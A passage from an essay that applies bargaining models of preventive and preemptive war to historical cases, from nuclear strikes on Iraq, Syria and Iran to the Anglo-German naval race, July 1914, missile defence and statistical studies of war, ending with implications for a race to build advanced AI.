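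Attacking Iran had meanwhile become less dangerous. In 2024 Israel damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had built up partly to deter an Israeli attack. On 13 June 2025, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. The United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and the underground plant at Fordow on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

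The timing of the attack on Iran fits the models better than the target does. Iran's programme had alarmed its rivals for years, and they attacked after its ability to retaliate had weakened. Iran was close enough to a weapon to frighten them but had none to deter them. The target fits less well because the nuclear sites were dispersed and deep underground, which made it uncertain how long an attack would delay the programme. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. In the running example, a one-year delay is worth only 0.50 to state 2, so an attack is worthwhile only if retaliation and the risk of a wider war are small.

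The attack also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium, which they had been measuring regularly. An attack that only delays a programme and makes it harder to monitor tends to lead to another, because suspicion grows as the programme recovers. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. The models predict this sequence for strikes that don't end a programme, although the nuclear programme was far from the only dispute between the three countries.

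### The cases compared

The table lists the beliefs of the state that considered an attack. Its entries are judgements made with knowledge of what happened afterwards, so the fit looks better than it would have in advance. Choosing famous cases adds to the problem, because little is written about programmes that did not worry a rival.

| Programme | Expected shift | What the worried state could see | Chance that an attack would work | Expected cost | What happened | Fits the models? |
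|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Large but gradual | Little | Low | Very high | No attack | Yes, but a weak test |
| China, 1963–64 | Disputed | Some sites, with serious errors | Delay of four or five years | High without Soviet help | No attack | Yes |
| China, 1969 | Moderate | Main sites | Uncertain | High, since China had the bomb | Soviet threat, then talks | Mostly |
| Iraq, 1981 | Very large | One main site | High | Low | Israeli attack | Yes |
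| North Korea, 1994 | Large | Plutonium plants | High at known sites | Very high | Agreement, which later collapsed | Yes |
| Iraq, 2003 | Large | Little, then more | High | Low | American-led invasion | In part |
| Syria, 2007 | Large | One site | High | Low for Israel, higher for the United States | Israeli attack | Yes |
| Iran, 2015 | Large | Much, under the agreement | Limited | High | Agreement, which the United States left | Yes, except for who broke it |
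| Iran, 2025–26 | Large | Less than before | Limited | Lower than before | Attacks, then another war | Mostly |

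## What other rivalries and statistical studies show

The cases so far concern one kind of weapon, and historians know them well because officials were alarmed enough to write about them. Great powers have also feared each other's battleships, armies and missile defences. Political scientists have tested the models' predictions against lists of all the wars between states since 1816.

### Britain and Germany at sea

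Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Its navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, did not expect to match the British fleet, but he wanted one strong enough that Britain, even if it won a naval war, would lose too many ships to face its other rivals. Until the fleet reached that size, he expected Germany to be in a "danger zone" in which Britain had a reason to destroy the fleet. During that period, Britain was in the position of state 1 in Powell's model, just before the shift in power.

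Germany's fear of a surprise British attack had a precedent. In 1807 British forces bombarded neutral Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Admiral John Fisher, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1904, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should do the same to the German fleet, and the king told him he must be mad. In 1905 a junior navy minister, Arthur Lee, said publicly that the navy would strike before the other side had time to read about the war in the newspapers. Two years later, a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the German port of Kiel.

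Britain did not attack, and the models suggest why. Battleships took two or three years to build, so power shifted slowly, and Britain could respond in its own shipyards. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then the navy minister, announced that Britain would keep 60 percent more modern battleships than Germany already planned to have, and would build two for every ship Germany added to its plans. If Germany had 10 ships and Britain had 16, one more German ship would make it 11 against 18, so each addition would leave Germany slightly further behind. An attack would also have achieved less than it had in 1807, because Germany could have built another fleet and Britain's army was too small to stop it.

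In 1909 Britain could count Germany's ships in harbour but not its orders for guns and armour, and ministers warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 modern battleships and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. Britain responded by ordering eight in a single year, but when the spring of 1912 came, Germany had only nine. Some of the alarming information came from H. H. Mulliner, the head of a British arms company that wanted orders. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in the technology industry's lobbying about an AI race with China, since companies with inside knowledge may gain from exaggerating a foreign threat.

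Britain and Germany tried several times to agree on limits to their navies. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a war on the Continent before Germany slowed its shipbuilding. Britain wanted the slowdown first and would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin and came back with the draft of a German law that added three battleships. The talks failed within weeks.

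Each side asked for something the other could not safely give. If Germany stopped building warships, it would lose years of work, while Britain could drop its promise of neutrality in a day. If Britain kept the promise, Germany might defeat France and Russia and then have the whole Continent's resources to build ships. A deal on ships alone might have avoided this problem, but Tirpitz meant his programme to gain political concessions from Britain.

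The Anglo-German naval race slowed even though the talks had failed. Germany spent more on its army from 1912, and in 1913 Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, though no treaty recorded this. Britain had slowed the race by outbuilding Germany, but by then the race had helped to push Britain towards France and Russia.

### Two motives for war in July 1914

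Germany turned back to its army because it feared Russia. A Russian programme approved in 1914 would add nearly half a million men by 1917, and new railways would bring them to the border faster. German war plans relied on defeating France before Russia was ready. According to RAND's monograph *Striking First* (2006), German leaders believed that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, that their ally Austria-Hungary would keep weakening, and that a major war was inevitable. They overestimated Russia's economic growth, and German military power was growing much faster than that of France, Russia's main ally.

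This was a preventive motive. A preemptive one appeared during the crisis, when Germany, Russia and France each wanted to strike before its enemies could. For very patient states, the earlier conditions for the two motives combine into one:

(Δ + 2f)(1 − d) > d.

Suppose Germany expected its chance of winning to fall by 0.2, that striking first was worth f = 0.05, and that war would destroy a fifth of the good. For war to follow, the left side must then exceed 0.2. The shift alone gives 0.16 and the attack advantage alone gives 0.08, so either would leave room for a deal. Together they give 0.24, and no deal holds. The war could not then be attributed to one motive, since neither would have been enough by itself.

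The order of events helps to separate these explanations. On 5 and 6 July, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened. None of the great powers was mobilising yet, so fear of an imminent attack cannot explain the promise. Fear of Russia's growth or of losing an ally can explain it.

Pressure to mobilise early came more than three weeks later. The Tsar ordered a general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening and ordered it again the next day, after his ministers argued that delay would leave Russia exposed. Germany's plan required its troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilising, which left almost no time for diplomacy once it mobilised. Even so, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, waited for Russia to mobilise first, partly so that Germans would see Russia as the aggressor. His government would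 probably not have waited if it had thought a day or two would decide the war.

Richard Betts (2003), in an essay also called *Striking First*, puts more weight on mobilisation. He calls 1914 the clearest example of the danger in preemption, because once one power began to mobilise, the rest had to follow or risk becoming victims of a first strike. That explains the last few days before the war well, but the fear of Russia better explains why Germany accepted the risk of war at the start.

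However, some of the best evidence for the preventive motive is weak. The foreign secretary, Jagow, recalled only later that the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged a preventive war that spring. Historians also dispute whether an aide to Bethmann rewrote the July entries in his own diary, where the chancellor is recorded describing Russia as an ever heavier nightmare.

No government tried to bargain over the shift itself. At the 1899 peace conference in The Hague, Russia proposed a five-year freeze on the size of armies, but Germany's delegate spoke against it and the conference dropped the idea. By July 1914 the governments were negotiating about Serbia, and no concession there would have changed how strong Germany expected the Russian army to be in 1917.

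### Missile defence

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow, and the United States planned its own. A working defence would have let its owner attack without fear of retaliation, so each side had reason to fear the other's system. The United States responded by fitting several warheads to each missile, which could overwhelm the interceptors and cost much less than they did.

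The 1972 ABM Treaty limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Against thousands of warheads, 100 interceptors offered little protection. The treaty avoided the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe because it needed no inspectors. A missile defence requires huge radars that take years to build, and satellites can photograph them. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

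That monitoring exposed a violation in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, at a site the treaty did not allow. The United States complained for six years, until the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. One radar could not defend a country, so the Americans had time to argue. Missiles with several warheads, the countermeasure to missile defenses, did more lasting harm than the cheating. Both sides kept them, and because one such missile could destroy several of the enemy's in their silos, they increased the advantage of striking first.

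In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme intended to make nuclear missiles useless. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm his country. Soviet scientists advised that decoys, extra warheads and faster-burning rockets would defeat such a system for a fraction of its price. At a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on confining the programme to laboratories and Reagan refused. A few months later Gorbachev dropped that condition for a deal on medium-range missiles, and in December 1987 the two signed a treaty abolishing them.

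The models predict that the Soviet Union would not attack. In the earlier example of a technology that ends retaliation, even a state certain to lose its deterrent did better to wait if war today would destroy nine tenths of the good. Only a far more patient state would have attacked. The Soviet Union also had years to respond and a cheap way of responding, and its own scientists doubted that the defence would work.

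Tensions remained high despite this restraint. Soviet intelligence agencies were then running a large operation looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and in November 1983 a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet officers. Historians disagree about how seriously leaders in Moscow took the threat. If there was a real danger of war, it came from the reciprocal fear that Schelling analysed.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia again responded with weapons meant to get past a defence, including the Poseidon torpedo. A treaty on AI could not rely on photographs of radars, because AI, as Rendall and colleagues point out, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

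### Counting preemptive and preventive wars

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter published a count of preemptive wars since 1816, meaning wars in which the attacker moved mainly because it expected to be attacked. He found three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in 1967. That is less than 4 percent of the 79 wars between states on the standard list up to 1997.

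Even that number may be too high. The RAND monograph calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguously preemptive one in a century. Betts approves of Israel's decision in 1967 but thinks American forces would almost certainly not have attacked China in 1950. Reiter's classification, though, depends on what Chinese leaders believed, not on whether they were right.

Reiter attributed the rarity mainly to the political damage a state suffers by attacking first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but she refused her army chief's request for an air strike because she expected to need American help. In the model, with d at 0.2, no division was safe once f, half the attack advantage, passed 0.125. If each state also lost 0.05 in support by striking first, that limit would rise to about 0.19.

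The count is therefore good reason to doubt that fear of surprise often starts a war by itself. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous that fear would be without precautions, since governments have spent heavily on warning systems and hidden forces to reduce the fear.

Preventive wars seem to be more common. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined the 79 wars from 1816 to 1997 that each had more than 1,000 battle casualties. Using an existing database of which states wanted to change the status quo, Lindley counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it.

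| Period | Share of wars that were preemptive or preventive |
|---|---|
| 1816–1997 | 19 to 33 percent, with 29 percent as the best estimate |
| 1815–1900 | 15 to 18 percent |
| After 1945 | 30 to 39 percent |

The databases don't record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so Lindley cannot separate preemptive from preventive motives. If only about three of the 79 wars were preemptive, most of the 23 or so in the best estimate must have been preventive. But the coding rule is crude, because a contented state may attack for other reasons and an ambitious one may fight a preventive war, as Germany arguably did in 1914.

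One of Lindley's results doesn't fit the model easily. States that started these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked. In the running example, a state with only a 0.3 chance of winning would never attack to prevent a shift, because it has too little to lose. Lindley takes the attackers' weakness as a sign of desperation. Alternatively, the measure of power, which combines population, steel, energy use, soldiers and military spending, may be a poor guide to who will win. By that measure Israel was much weaker than its enemies in 1967, but it defeated them in six days.

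The lists of wars also contain mistakes. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz checked 95 wars on the standard list and found that more than 30 percent needed a correction to at least one basic entry, such as who took part, who started the war or who won. Lindley's result depends on who started each war, so errors in that entry could change the estimate.

### Measuring the expected shift

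Powell's condition is about what leaders expect, but most data describe the power that states already have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson used a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and treated the forecast as a measure of what leaders would have expected. They found that the higher a state's expected future chance of winning a war, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. Of all the statistical work, this study comes closest to a direct test of the preventive motive, and it supports the theory.

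*Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a simpler test and finds a weaker result. It looks at pairs of countries that could plausibly have fought each other between 1816 and 2010 and measures how much their relative power changed in the following year. For example, if two countries have equal power scores and one grows by 20 percent while the other stays the same, the ratio of their scores falls from 1 to about 0.83, a shift of 0.17. Pairs facing larger shifts had more military disputes. The relationship was statistically significant, but the effect was too small to matter in practice.

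There are several reasons why the effect might look small even if the theory is right.

- The test uses the change that actually happened, which leaders may not have expected.
- It looks one year ahead, while German leaders in 1914 were thinking about 1917.
- Its disputes include threats and shows of force, most of which never became wars.
- It counts a shift of a given size the same whichever state gains.

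It could also exaggerate the effect. A dispute often leads states to recruit soldiers and spend more on arms, so the shift in power that appears the next year would be a result of the dispute, not its cause.

Powell's model also predicts a threshold below which shifts in power should have no effect on war and above which they should have a large one. The median shift in the textbook's data is 0.05, and Monteiro and Debs's *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) describes economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause a preventive war as exceedingly rare. An average over thousands of mostly quiet pairs of countries would therefore look much the same whether or not there was a strong effect in a few dangerous ones.

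### Allison's rising powers

The best-known statistic about power shifts comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. In *Destined for War* (2017), he listed 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. He named the pattern the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's growth and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison applied it to China and the United States.

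With only 16 cases, the 75 percent figure is imprecise even if the list is right. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. Critics object that the sample isn't random, because historians are more likely to notice rivalries that ended in war than rising powers that alarmed nobody. If Allison had missed ten peaceful cases, the rate would fall to 46 percent.

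Allison's cases also group together wars with different causes. He lists the First World War as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain, but as the political scientist Joseph Nye has pointed out, Germany was itself afraid of a rising Russia. If Germany was waging a preventive war, it should be listed as the power that feared decline, a distinction that the bargaining models include and Allison's count omits.

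*The Past and Future of War*, which draws on wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers, argues instead that the most aggressive states are rising powers that want recognition and dominant ones that want hegemony. On this view, the pursuit of standing causes more wars than the search for security, and the largest wars mostly come from miscalculation. A concern for standing can fit the models, since states can bargain over status too. But if rising powers usually start the wars, fewer of them were preventive attacks than Allison's image of a fearful ruling power suggests.

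Both of Allison's cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany within Europe, stayed peaceful. Nuclear weapons may explain why the Cold War did, as the models would predict, but two cases are too few to establish that.

### Gaps in the record

The theory predicts that states will usually find a bargain, but bargains are much harder to count than wars. Between 1895 and 1903, Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border, the right to build a canal in Central America and the boundary of Alaska. Each settlement looks minor, but together they show a declining power conceding gradually to a rising one. Allison counts this case, but many smaller ones must have left no more trace than a few treaties or a government's decision not to order ships.

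Rivals may also stay at peace for reasons unrelated to bargaining. Treistman (2017), in *The Preemptive Paradox*, argues that great powers rarely strike rising powers because they worry more about rivals that can already harm them. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. If so, American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of how a government without the same scruples would act.

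Leaders' beliefs are the hardest part to measure. Bell and Johnson's forecast estimates what a careful observer would have expected, but leaders often act on mistaken expectations. British ministers in 1909 feared 17 German ships when nine were coming, and German leaders in 1914 expected too much of Russia's economy. A forecast built from accurate data will therefore misstate what leaders believed in just the cases where a mistake led to war. Diaries and minutes are a better guide, but they mostly survive for a few governments, and officials sometimes wrote them with later readers in mind.

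The number of relevant cases is also small. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts an average of one great-power war per decade over five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945. Few of these wars involved a new technology. On perhaps four occasions after 1945, a great power feared that another's weapons would soon transform their rivalry: the Soviet bomb, the Chinese bomb as seen from Washington and later from Moscow, and Reagan's missile defence. None led to a full-scale attack. Even if these cases were independent, which they were not, four peaceful outcomes out of four would still be compatible with a chance of war as high as 53 percent each time.

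In the past, leads in military technology have been short, and none let the leader impose its will for long.

| Technology | First state to have it | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship, 1906 | Britain | 3 years over Germany |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | United States | 4 years over the Soviet Union |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Soviet Union | 15 months over the United States |
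| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, 1970 | United States | 4 to 5 years over the Soviet Union |

The atomic bomb came closest to the advantage that some writers expect from AI. Yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, so Soviet leaders evidently did not think the American monopoly was decisive. None of the leading states in these cases had a weapon that could improve itself or design its successor, as advanced AI might. A government that expected its rival's lead to grow in this way would face a larger shift in power than any in these cases, and the models suggest it would be more tempted to attack.
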